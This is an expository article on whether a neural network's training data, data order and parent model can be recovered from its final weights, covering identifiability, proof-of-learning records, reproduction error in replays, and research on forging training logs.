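# Whether a Model's Training History Can Be Identified from Its Final Weights

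## What would it mean to read a model's history from its weights?

Modern AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. What a network computes depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Developers who publish a model often release the weights and little else. They leave out the training history, which includes the data and its order, the starting weights, the settings, the computing power and any earlier model they built on. Finding out how much of that history can be recovered from the weights alone requires both mathematics and experiments.

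People want to know a model's training history partly for accountability. Owners of copyrighted or private material want assurance that a developer did not train on it, and developers want to show that their data was lawful, as Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. The European Union's AI Act, which Glukhov (2026) quotes in *Position*, requires "identification and traceability of the AI system". When a model behaves badly, engineers would also like to attribute the behaviour to particular training examples. Governments may come to want this history too, because states that agreed to halt or limit AI development would need to check one another's training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours such an agreement, lists possible methods in its *Summary* (2026), including logging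 what the chips in a datacenter do and re-running part of that work on hardware both sides trust.

### How training produces weights

Before the first update, a program sets the weights to random values, typically drawn from a bell-shaped or flat distribution centred on zero. A pseudorandom generator computes these values from a single number, the seed, so anyone with the seed and the same generator can reproduce them. A seed usually also determines how the program shuffles the training examples and divides them into batches, the groups it processes together.

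For each batch the program computes a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the model's outputs and the correct ones. It then computes the gradient of the loss: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Finally it moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent, and Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, and Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, both write its update rule in essentially this form:

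w(t+1) = w(t) − η × (1/b) × [∇ℓ(w(t), z₁) + ∇ℓ(w(t), z₂) + … + ∇ℓ(w(t), z_b)]

Here w(t) is the full list of weights after t updates, and w(0) is the list of starting values. The batch contains b examples, z₁ to z_b, each an input paired with its correct output. The loss on one example is ℓ, and its gradient ∇ℓ is a list with one entry per weight. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the move. Each update subtracts the learning rate times the batch's average gradient from the current weights.

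For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and outputs wx for an input x. If the loss on an example (x, y) is ½(wx − y)², the gradient is (wx − y)x. For a batch containing only the example (1, 2), the gradient is −2, so with a learning rate η of 0.1 the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2. Developers of real models repeat this step many thousands of times, often with refinements such as Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. Each step still uses the old weights and a batch to compute new weights.

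### Identifiability

The training steps, chained together, form a function F that maps a history h to the final weights F(h). *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) states that, with no other source of randomness, two runs with the same starting values and the same series of batches would end in identical models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, calls the weights the "nearly-deterministic result" of the settings, the seed and the sequence of data. They are only nearly deterministic because of rounding, which is discussed below.

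Reading the history from the weights means running F backwards, and how far anyone can do so depends on which histories share an output. Statisticians call the property at issue identifiability. Take some fact about the history, such as whether a certain novel was in the data, and write q(h) for the answer when the history is h. The fact is identifiable if, for all admissible histories h and h′,

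F(h) = F(h′) implies q(h) = q(h′).

In other words, no two histories that differ on the fact could have led to the same weights. The entire history is identifiable only if F never maps two histories to the same weights. This is a very strong condition, and the one-weight model does not meet it. A batch containing the example (2, 1) also has gradient −2 and gives the weight 0.2. Someone who knew the starting value, the learning rate and that training consisted of one step on one example could recover the product xy = 2, but neither x nor y.

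Partial recovery of this kind also occurs in less trivial models. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, show that for a two-layer linear network, the equations they use for reconstruction determine only a weighted sum over the training examples, not the examples themselves. They also distinguish whether the weights determine the data from whether anyone has a search method that can find it. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, objects that researchers have tended to blame the method when a reconstruction fails, although the model may be the cause. For example, fitting a straight line to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives y = x, and so does fitting one to (1, 1) and (2, 2), so no method can tell from the line alone which dataset was used.

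What can be identified from the weights depends on which histories the definition counts as "admissible". If a history may begin from any starting values, then one history always fits, in which training began at the final weights and nothing happened afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes this fake history. If it is admissible, no fact about which data shaped the weights is ever identifiable, so any useful claim needs restrictions, for instance that the starting values came from a known generator and a short seed.

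Some standards are weaker than strict identifiability. Choi and colleagues require what they call uniqueness, which means that a developer cannot find a second dataset that would yield the same weights through honest training, even given a large amount of time. Other histories might exist under this standard, as long as the developer cannot find them. A still weaker standard requires only evidence that makes some histories much more probable than others. Most of the experimental work provides this last type of evidence. *idSCD* (2026), which presents a method for identifying training datasets from inside a model, advises readers to treat its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

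The relation between training histories and weights can also be confused with the relation between weights and behaviour. Glukhov argues that neither behaviour nor internal structure gives a trained model a definite identity, since many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. This has no direct bearing on whether many histories lead to one set of weights, and someone who has the actual list can see which of the equivalent versions it is.

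### Five questions about the past

"Can you tell how it was trained?" may be any of several questions, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

The hardest task is to identify the exact dataset and its order. A full answer would contain as much information as the data itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes the privacy side of the problem in terms of how many reconstructions remain feasible after an adversary has used all the available information. The exact dataset can be identified only if a single reconstruction remains.

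Whether one given example was in the data is a much more modest question, since the answer is yes or no. Researchers use the term "membership inference" for a statistical test of this. The test is difficult because the signal is faint. A single example contributes one term to the average in one batch, or in a handful of batches, and every later batch moves the weights again.

The rough mixture of sources (how much code, how much medicine, how much Spanish) is easier to identify, because thousands of examples push the weights in a common direction. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) studied small sets of add-on weights that developers train on top of an existing model. The study used three fine-tunes for each of 18 datasets, with the third trained on a fresh random sample of the text. For 15 of the datasets, this sample shared few examples with the first. The study's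 methods still matched fine-tunes to the right dataset at least 98% of the time, against about 6% for guessing. The trace therefore reflects the general character of the dataset and hardly at all the particular examples. When the dataset was new and the methods had to identify only its subject area, accuracy fell to between 41% and 65%.

Telling which training examples came early and which came late requires large groups of them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models tend to assign higher probability to text from later in training. Noise hides this effect in any single passage, but the trend is clear over many passages.

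The parent model is usually the easiest part of a model's history to identify. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts from billions of values that no independent training run would reach, and a short further run usually changes them only slightly.

This ranking is a rule of thumb, since a strange passage that appeared hundreds of times may be easier to detect than a small share of some bland source. However, someone who knows the exact dataset and order can always answer the questions about membership, mixture and timing, while answers to those questions don't necessarily reveal the exact dataset and order. The easier questions may also be answerable when the hardest one is not. For example, a proof that two datasets can produce the same weights shows that the exact dataset can't be identified in that case, but the parent model may still be identifiable.

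### Weights, claims and records

How much anyone can establish also depends on the information they have. An outsider who downloads a model has to recover facts about its history from the final weights alone, without any account of how it was trained.

Often, though, the investigator has a specific claim to test, such as a developer's claim that the model was trained on a certain dataset or a rival's claim that it descends from theirs. Testing a claim is generally easier than recovering a history, because the investigator can work out what the claim implies and check whether the model fits. In the method of Kuditipudi and colleagues, Alice has trained a model on shuffled data and kept the order. She suspects that Bob's model derives from hers, so she measures the correlation between the probability that Bob's model gives each of her training examples and the example's place in her order.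 She then compares this with the correlations for many random reshufflings of the same examples. If Bob's model has nothing to do with her run, her true order is just one more random shuffle, and its correlation will beat those of 999 others only about one time in a thousand. Alice doesn't have to work backwards from Bob's model, and in this case she doesn't even need its weights. But she learns only that the two models are connected, and the test could not have told her the order if she had not known it.

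The richest situation is one where the developer hands over a training record, a log of the run that papers variously call a transcript, trace or proof of learning. Jia and colleagues give it four parts:

- checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights at intervals during training;
- the indices of the examples in each batch, in order;
- signatures of those examples, short fingerprints that stop anyone from substituting other data later;
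- the settings, such as the learning rate, the design of the network and the choice of update rule.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* adds the random seed and, for optimizers like Adam, the running averages for each checkpoint. An investigator with this record can start from one checkpoint, apply the listed batches and check whether they produce the next checkpoint. Protocols that build on this need many further safeguards. Thudi and colleagues observe that even a perfect replay shows only that a step is plausible, not that it took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the MIRI report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes the ideal as proof that a record is "the only feasible one" that leads to the observed weights, but concedes that this may be impossible to know.

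### Why an honest replay comes out slightly different

The replayed checkpoint usually differs a little from the logged one even when everyone is honest. This difference, called the reproduction error, arises because computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, on a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

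Every update involves very long sums, which graphics chips (GPUs) split across thousands of parallel lanes in patterns that vary with the hardware. Software may also choose a different routine from one run to the next based on a quick speed test, which Suliman and colleagues give as a cause of the error. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the order of addition is the dominant factor. Donaghy and colleagues describe several others: some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and some with two, some treat extremely small numbers as zero, and the same seed produces different random numbers on different makes of chip.

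Discrepancies in the last digit can grow during training. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, with everything else held equal, produced a substantially different finished model. This is why investigators replay short segments between checkpoints instead of the whole run, and why they accept a segment that lands within some tolerance of the logged result. A false history that lands equally close would also pass, so researchers have had to measure how the errors from replaying a true history compare in size with those from a false one.

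Reproduction error can be avoided, however. Many software packages offer a deterministic mode, which makes a computation repeat exactly on the same machine, though not necessarily on another. Donaghy and colleagues went further and fixed the order of every sum, which slowed the computation somewhat but lets anyone replay any step of their run on several makes of chip and get the same bits. *CertiSum* (2026) makes training identical across AMD and NVIDIA chips in a low-precision number format, often running faster than ordinary training in a more precise one.

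Exact replay needs no tolerance, so a history that leads only to nearly the same weights no longer counts as a match. Donaghy and colleagues say that the final fingerprint of their run "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared. Under the definition above, a matching replay establishes that the declared history leads to these weights. It would rule out every other history only if no other admissible history led to the same bits, and bitwise-reproducible arithmetic does not guarantee that by itself.

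## Why can different data lead to the same weights?

The simplest cases come from statistics, where a fitting procedure often uses only a few totals computed from the data. Wynne's two datasets from the previous section, {(0, 0), (1, 1)} and {(1, 1), (2, 2)}, share a fitted line, and the algebra makes it clear why. Linear regression picks the line y = mx + c with the smallest total squared error, and that line must satisfy two equations:

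m Σx² + c Σx = Σxy

m Σx + c n = Σy

Here n is the number of points and Σ means a sum over all of them. The individual points appear only inside these sums. The first dataset gives m + c = 1 and m + 2c = 1, so m = 1 and c = 0. The second gives 5m + 3c = 5 and 3m + 2c = 3, which have the same solution.

Statisticians call a summary like this one (n and the four totals) a sufficient statistic. The fitted model depends on the data only through this summary. If T(D) is the summary of a dataset D, then T(D) = T(D′) implies that D and D′ lead to the same fit. The converse does not hold. Wynne's two datasets have different totals but the same fitted line, because the procedure reduces the five numbers to two.

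A richer model can reveal more of the summary. Wynne considers a Bayesian model, which outputs a distribution over the possible values of a parameter instead of one best value. If the parameter is the centre of a cloud of N points, under standard assumptions the distribution has a mean of Σx/(N + 1) and a variance of 1/(N + 1). We can calculate N from the variance, and then the sum of the points from N and the mean, but we can't recover anything else about the points. For example, the datasets {1, 3} and {2, 2} both give a mean of 4/3 and a variance of 1/3.

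Wynne's theorem extends this reasoning to neural networks. Suppose someone has the released weights w* and searches for a dataset that fits them. Define the features of an example as its gradient at w*, which is the change in the weights that this example would call for. Wynne proves that the gap between the true data and a candidate dataset, as far as this search can measure it, is the distance between their summed features:

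‖[∇ℓ(w*, z₁) + … + ∇ℓ(w*, z_N)] − [a₁∇ℓ(w*, z′₁) + … + a_M∇ℓ(w*, z′_M)]‖

The true examples are z₁ to z_N, the candidates are z′₁ to z′_M, and the multipliers a₁ to a_M let one candidate stand for several examples. When the distance is zero, the search cannot improve on the candidate dataset, however different it looks from the true one. The search can therefore recover only the features that the model uses. Wynne tried the Bayesian version on a regression that predicts the test scores of 434 children from their mothers' IQ scores. The search converged on the correct number of children and the correct means and variances of both sets of scores, as the theory predicts for that model.

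The theorem allows the weights of large networks to reveal a lot about their training data. Wider and deeper networks have more weights, so their gradients distinguish more datasets, and Wynne points out that the same richness usually makes a model more accurate. Because the true sum is unknown, Wynne assumes for the search that training continued until the gradient of the whole training objective reached zero. Developers of large language models usually stop training long before that, so the final weights also depend on the starting values and the order of the data.

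### One weight, two targets

A single weight is enough to show how order comes in. Take the one-weight model from the previous section, fix every input at 1 so that the output is simply w, and set the learning rate to 0.5. A step on the target y is then

w ← w + 0.5(y − w),

which moves the weight halfway to the target. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and training takes two steps.

| Targets | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 |
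|---|---|---|
| 1, then 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 3, then 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3, then 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The first two runs use different data and end at exactly the same weight. The third run uses the same data as the first in the opposite order and ends somewhere else, because the most recent target counts for most. The general formula is

w(2) = ¼w(0) + ¼y₁ + ½y₂,

so with a start at 0, every pair of targets for which y₁ + 2y₂ = 7 ends at 1.75. If the starting value is unknown too, there are even more possibilities. A run that starts at 4 and trains twice on the target 1 goes to 2.5 and then to 1.75.

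Knowing only that training started at 0 and took two steps isn't enough to recover the targets from the final weight of 1.75. But if we also know that the targets were 1 and 3, we can tell which came first.

A training record that includes the intermediate weights would also distinguish the first two runs, whose weights are 0.5 and 1.5 after one step. In this model, a record of the weights at every step determines every target, because rearranging the update gives y = w(t) + 2(w(t+1) − w(t)).

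Longer runs also lose information through rounding. Each step halves the influence of everything before it, so after 20 steps the first target contributes less than a millionth of its value to the weight. Changing that target from 1 to 3 shifts the result by about 0.000002. If the computer stores the weight to three decimal places, this difference disappears and both runs end with the same weight. In neural networks, though, tiny early differences can also grow during training, as the previous section described.

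### Averaging within a batch

If both targets go into one batch, the update depends only on their average. The batches {1, 3}, {2, 2} and {0, 4} all have an average of 2, so each moves the weight from 0 to 1, then to 1.5, then to 1.75, and so on. Even a complete set of checkpoints can't distinguish these batches, because from any given starting value they produce the same weight at every step.

How far does the same averaging hide data in networks with many weights? For fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, Suliman and colleagues prove that different data can give the same gradient in some cases and cannot in others. For a batch of one example, they show that two different examples can never give the same gradient if the network is a standard classifier and each example has a single correct class. The reason is easiest to see in a model with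 one layer that has a bias, a constant added to the output, as well as weights. The gradient for the bias is the error on the example, and the gradient for a weight is that error times the input, so dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the input. The model wx in the previous section had no bias, which is why the examples (1, 2) and (2, 1) could share a gradient.

Larger batches are different. Let d be the number of inputs per example, b the number of examples in the batch and d₁ the number of units in the first layer. Suliman and colleagues prove that if

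db > d₁(d + b),

then infinitely many other batches give exactly the same gradient. The left side counts the numbers that someone is free to alter. The right side counts the conditions that the alterations must meet: they must leave the sums computed by the first layer unchanged for every example (d₁b conditions) and leave the gradient for the first layer's weights unchanged (d₁d conditions). With more unknowns than linear conditions, there are infinitely many solutions.

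For example, a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. A batch of 32 such images contains 25,088 numbers, and a first layer of 8 units imposes only 6,528 conditions. The inequality holds for this batch as long as the first layer has at most 30 units. Modern networks are usually far wider than that. Because the inequality is sufficient but not necessary, this proof doesn't settle whether different data can lead to the same weights in those networks.

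The altered images usually contain invalid pixel values, since a computer image allows only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find an altered batch of valid images and conjecture that the task may be infeasible. Their altered batch also matches the original only at the current weights. The batches {1, 3} and {2, 2} agree at every value of w, but in a network the conditions for a match change as soon as the weights do, so someone would have to construct a new substitute at every step.

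An approximate match is easier to get than an exact one. The average gradient of a large batch varies little from one random batch to another, and Thudi and colleagues use this to argue that one dataset can replace another, a substitution they call forging.

### Merging and splitting examples

Averaging also limits what we can infer from the end point of training. If the one-weight model trains on full batches until the gradient is zero, the weight settles at the mean of the targets. A final value of 2 could equally have come from the targets {1, 3}, {2, 2}, {0, 4} or {2}, so it doesn't determine even the number of examples.

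Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove something similar for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. They rely on an earlier theorem about networks built from ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. With enough training and under certain conditions, such a network approaches a state in which its weights, up to an overall scale, equal

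λ₁y₁∇Φ(w, x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(w, xₙ),

where Φ is the network's output, each label y is 1 or −1, and no λ is negative. Only the examples on the margin, those the network classifies correctly by the smallest amount, can have a λ above zero. All the others drop out of the equation, and adding more of them would not disturb it.

The weights don't uniquely determine the examples on the margin either. Suppose two of these examples have the same label and activate the same units. As long as the active units stay the same, a two-layer network's gradient changes linearly with the input, so one example at a weighted average of the two can replace them both. This is the same step as replacing {1, 3} with {2}. Conversely, two examples on opposite sides of a single example can replace it, provided that both have the same label and activate the same units as the original. Repeating these steps produces infinitely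 many datasets that satisfy the equation. If the training examples leave some direction of the input space unused, as images with always-black pixels do, the alternatives can even lie arbitrarily far from the true data.

Refael and colleagues show that these alternative datasets satisfy the conditions that hold at the end of training, but not that training on them from the original starting values would produce the original weights. Many networks could satisfy the conditions for a given dataset, and which one training reaches depends partly on the starting values. The result is strong evidence against methods that use the end conditions alone, but it does not prove that two complete training histories lead to the same weights. It also doesn't account for what the investigator already knows about the data, such as the range of valid pixel values, which matters a great deal when trying to recover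 data from weights.

### Counting histories

Each case so far of different data leading to the same weights has depended on the details of a model. A cruder argument depends on almost none of those details, because it only compares the number of possible datasets with the number of possible finished models.

Consider an illustrative language model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. Together they hold

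8 × 10⁹ × 16 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits,

so there are at most 2 to that power different finished models. Suppose the model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 128,000. Specifying one token takes log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits, and specifying the whole sequence takes

15 × 10¹² × 16.97 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits,

about 2,000 times as many. If the starting values and settings are fixed and the arithmetic is deterministic, each sequence leads to exactly one finished model. There are vastly more sequences than models, so some different sequences must end in the same weights. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle. Storing each weight in 32 bits would double the first figure and make no difference to the conclusion.

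The comparison comes out differently for the order of the data. Divided into passages of 8,192 tokens, the same data makes about 1.8 billion training sequences. An investigator who already had all of them and lacked only their order would need log₂(n!) bits, where n is 1.8 billion. This is approximately

n × (log₂ n − 1.44) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁹ × 29.3 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁰ bits,

which is less than half of what the weights can hold. Counting alone therefore forces no two orders to collide. Some do anyway, since shuffling the sequences within a batch leaves its average unchanged. If each batch contains 1,024 sequences, these shuffles account for about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ of the 5.3 × 10¹⁰ bits. That holds in exact arithmetic. On a real chip, rounding may separate the two histories.

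For a short fine-tuning run, counting also doesn't show that some different datasets must lead to the same weights. Specifying ten million tokens from the same vocabulary takes about 1.7 × 10⁸ bits, roughly a thousandth of what the weights can hold.

Even where the argument applies, it has severe limits. Nearly all sequences of 15 trillion tokens are gibberish, so the basic count doesn't show that two datasets anyone would train on ever lead to the same weights. Counting only readable text gets somewhat further. If we start with one readable collection of that length and allow a choice between two synonyms once in every 100 tokens, we get 1.5 × 10¹¹ independent choices. That is slightly more than the number of bits in the weights, so at least two of the resulting readable collections must share their final weights. But we can't use this count to determine whether any particular pair of plausible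 datasets does.

The counting argument also doesn't provide a way to find a collision. A cryptographic fingerprint function maps files of any length to a short string, so collisions must exist, but people rely on these functions because finding one is infeasible in practice. Nobody designed gradient descent to make collisions hard to find, and for the one-weight model anyone can find them by hand. The counting argument doesn't establish how hard they are to find for a large network.

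Even if many datasets lead to the same weights, those weights may still determine the answer to a narrower question, such as whether a certain novel was in the data. Proving that they don't would require two datasets that produce the same weights, only one of which contains the novel, and counting alone does not show that such a pair exists.

### Weights that the data never moves

Some weights are uninformative about the data for the more basic reason that the training examples never move them. In the first layer of a network, the gradient for a weight is the weight's input multiplied by an error signal. If that input is zero in every training example, the gradient is zero at every step.

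Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, prove that such a weight ends at

w(T) = c × w(0),

where T is the number of steps and the factor c depends only on T and the settings. Without weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, c is 1 and the weight stays exactly where it started. To see this in the example above, add a second weight v, attached to an input that is always zero, and let v start at 0.3. Training on 1 then 3, or on any other targets, leaves v at 0.3. If weight decay removes 0.1% of v at each step, then after 1,000 steps v is 0.3 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11, again whatever the targets were. Someone who knew the settings and the number of steps could divide by c and recover the starting value.

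The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent and several common refinements, provided that the learning-rate schedule does not depend on the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues exclude some combinations of settings, including a version of Adam that adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it. The weight's path still does not depend on the data in that case, but its final value is no longer a fixed multiple of its initial value. They also exclude a form of gradient clipping that shrinks the whole gradient when it gets too large. If the gradient includes the decay, the data can affect how fast a weight shrinks even when it does not otherwise affect that weight.

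In one experiment, networks were trained to compute the day of the week from a date. Each possible leading digit of the year had its own input, and training used only dates from 1900 to 2099, so the inputs for other centuries were always zero. More dates from the same two centuries could not have changed the weights on those inputs. The trained networks named the right day for 6.7% to 15.4% of dates in the unseen centuries, while guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

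Units inside a network can also be stuck. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum is zero or negative for every training example, its output and gradient are both zero on all of them. In the simplest case, a unit that starts out inactive on all the data stays inactive, and its weights keep their initial values apart from any weight decay.

In language models, the training data has little effect on some of the weights for rare and unused tokens. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary and looks it up only when the token appears in the input. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of barely trained tokens, explains that if a model uses separate embeddings for reading and predicting, only weight decay changes the input embedding of a token absent from a training step. If the token never appears, its embedding gradually shrinks towards zero, or stays at its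 initial value if there is no decay. *STRATA* (2020) examined models of program code whose vocabularies contained huge numbers of rare variable names, and found that training left 90% of the randomly initialised embeddings virtually unchanged. *From Where Words Come* (2026) lists known unused vocabulary entries in the newer coding models CodeGemma, Qwen 2.5 Coder and StarCoder2.

Training can still change the weights of an unused token. Google's Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, 99 of them deliberately unused. *To See the Unseen* (2026) found that, in every model it examined, the embeddings of those 99 were more similar to one another than the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen tokens were. Independent random starting values would not produce this pattern. The likely cause is that the model also uses its input embeddings to predict the next token. Each training step lowers the probability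 of incorrect tokens, and an unused token is never correct, so the data pushes all 99 embeddings in much the same direction.

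## Does this happen in real neural networks?

Most of the examples so far were small enough to work out by hand. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether one dataset can replace another in networks that people actually train, and about how close the match must be to matter. They have focused more on training records than on final weights, asking whether different batches would account for the same checkpoints in the record of a real run.

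In 2021 Thudi and colleagues gave this question a precise form. Suppose a developer trains on a dataset D and logs every checkpoint w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on. A second dataset D′ forges D with error ε if, for every such log, batches from D′ can take the place of the original batches while all the checkpoints stay as they were, and each replayed step satisfies

‖w(t+1) − g(w(t), B′(t))‖ ≤ ε.

Here B′(t) is the replacement batch, and g(w, B) gives the weights after one update from w on batch B. The double bars mean ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all the weights. Thudi and colleagues call a pair of datasets forgeable if each forges the other.

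When ε is zero, this relation is very strong. Thudi and colleagues prove that two datasets are forgeable without error exactly when they can produce the same sequences of weights from the same start. Any ε above zero makes the relation much weaker, because each replayed step starts from the logged checkpoint and errors don't accumulate. For example, in the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.5, the batch {2, 2} takes the weight from 0 to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75. The batch {2, 2.1} averages 2.05, so replaying any of these steps with it misses the logged weight by 0.025, and the substitution passes if ε is 0.025. But a run that really trained on {2, 2.1} would go to 1.025, 1.5375 and about 1.794, drifting further from the log at each step.

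How far such a run drifts depends on the loss. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that if the loss is bowl-shaped around the original path, the learning rate is small enough, and the mismatches between gradients stay small, the final weights differ by less than the first mismatch. The paper also constructs a one-weight loss with two valleys, where the final weights differ by more than the first mismatch. Training starts near the ridge between the valleys and takes 20 steps. The original data leads to a weight of −2, and changing only the first example from −0.5 to 0.2 leads to a weight of 2. Neural networks generally have losses with many valleys, so a forged record with small errors does not prove that two datasets lead to the same final weights.

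### Averages over large batches

Thudi and colleagues have a statistical reason to expect forgeries. Suppose that every example is an independent random draw from one source. At any given weights, the update from a single random example has a mean μ and a total variance σ², summed over all the weights. Averaging b examples leaves the mean alone and divides the variance by b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a batch's update lands at a distance of ε or more from μ is at most

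σ² / (bε²).

Two batches that both land within ε of μ are within 2ε of each other, whatever examples they contain. As b grows, the bound shrinks towards zero, so with large enough batches nearly any batch could replace nearly any other. To cover entire datasets, Thudi and colleagues multiply the chances of success over every step of every run that D allows. If D′ contains n batches and D allows α runs of at most m steps each, then D′ forges D with error 2ε with a probability of at least

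[(1 − p)(1 − pⁿ)]^(mα), where p = σ²/(bε²)

and σ² is now the largest variance at any of the weights that those runs visit.

This guarantee requires enormous batches. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, p is 10¹²/b. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative until the batch has more than 10¹² examples. Guaranteeing a 99% chance for a single record of 10,000 steps requires batches of about 10¹⁸ examples. These figures are somewhat too high, because σ² is the variance of the update, which includes the learning rate. If the gradient has a variance of 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, then σ² is 0.0001 and the bound becomes informative above 10⁸ examples. MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset on which Thudi and colleagues ran their tests, has 60,000 training images.

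In their most general theorem, Thudi and colleagues let the batch size grow without limit and assume an endless supply of fresh examples from a source in which any exact example has zero probability. They prove that almost every dataset is part of some larger dataset that an entirely separate one can forge, but they don't prove that the original dataset can itself be forged. The zero-probability assumption can't hold exactly for digital images because, as Suliman and colleagues note, only finitely many of them exist.

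Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution, so real batches may agree much more closely than it guarantees. To test this, Thudi and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01. In each of 100 trials, they chose a random checkpoint and image, took a training step on a batch containing the image, and searched random batches without it for the one that produced the closest weights. With 1,000 images per batch, the closest weights differed from the logged weights by about 10⁻⁶, although a separate comparison of batch sizes gave about 10⁻⁵ for large batches. Errors were several orders of magnitude larger for the smallest batches. When the replacement batches were drawn from a pool of only 1,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

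Thudi and colleagues concluded that forging is practical, and therefore that nobody can prove from a model's weights or training log that the model has forgotten particular data. But they declined to say how large an error a checker should accept, and they acknowledged that some checking schemes might catch their forgeries.

### Should a checker accept any error?

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other set of samples can produce exactly the same update at a given checkpoint. The conditions are quick to check, and every sampled checkpoint met them. In a summary of a talk about this work, Baluta presents the test as a way for courts to resolve lawsuits in which artists accuse companies of training on their work.

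Linear algebra shows why such guarantees are possible. If two batches of the same size have the same average gradient, then adding up the gradients in one batch and subtracting those in the other gives zero. If the gradients of all the examples in the dataset are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless all the multipliers are zero, this can happen only when the two batches are identical. The one-weight model can't satisfy this condition because each of its gradients is a single number, so different batches such as {1, 3} and {2, 2} can have the same average gradient. The version of LeNet that Suliman and colleagues used has 61,706 weights, and each gradient has one entry per weight, so the gradients of all 60,000 MNIST images could be linearly independent.

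These results are compatible with those of Thudi and colleagues, because a network may have no perfect substitutes for a batch but still have many close ones. The disagreement is over whether a checker should tolerate any error. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues hold that a checker with the original seeds, software and hardware should see no error, since the computation is deterministic. Any discrepancy, they say, therefore points to foul play. All the approximate forgeries fail under this rule.

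Suliman and colleagues accept the zero-error rule when the checker has the original equipment, and suggest that high-stakes uses such as medical models may require it. They consider the rule unrealistic otherwise, because a different chip produces small errors even when everyone is honest. They also point out that Baluta and colleagues analyzed only replacements drawn from the rest of the training data, so their analysis does not rule out a perfect match using examples from outside that data.

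### How large honest errors are

If a checker tolerates some error, the obvious standard is the error that honest replays produce. Suliman and colleagues measured this error on four networks. They recorded a training run for each, recomputed every checkpoint ten times from the one before it, and noted the largest distance from the recorded weights.

In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the errors ranged from about 10⁻⁸ for LeNet to at most 10⁻⁶ for a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Increasing the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the errors by at most a factor of ten. Larger networks did not consistently have larger errors, and the transformer had larger errors than an image network with almost nine times as many weights.

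Two weights near 0.1 that each differ in their last binary digit are enough to produce a distance of 10⁻⁸, since neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart. Reaching 10⁻⁶ would take such differences in about 18,000 weights, more than a quarter of LeNet's total.

Errors are much larger when training uses 16-bit formats, as developers often do to save time. The format float16 keeps 10 binary digits of precision after the leading one, and bfloat16 keeps only 7. Suliman and colleagues report these largest errors:

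| Network and training data | Weights | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| Small VGG network, colour photographs | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

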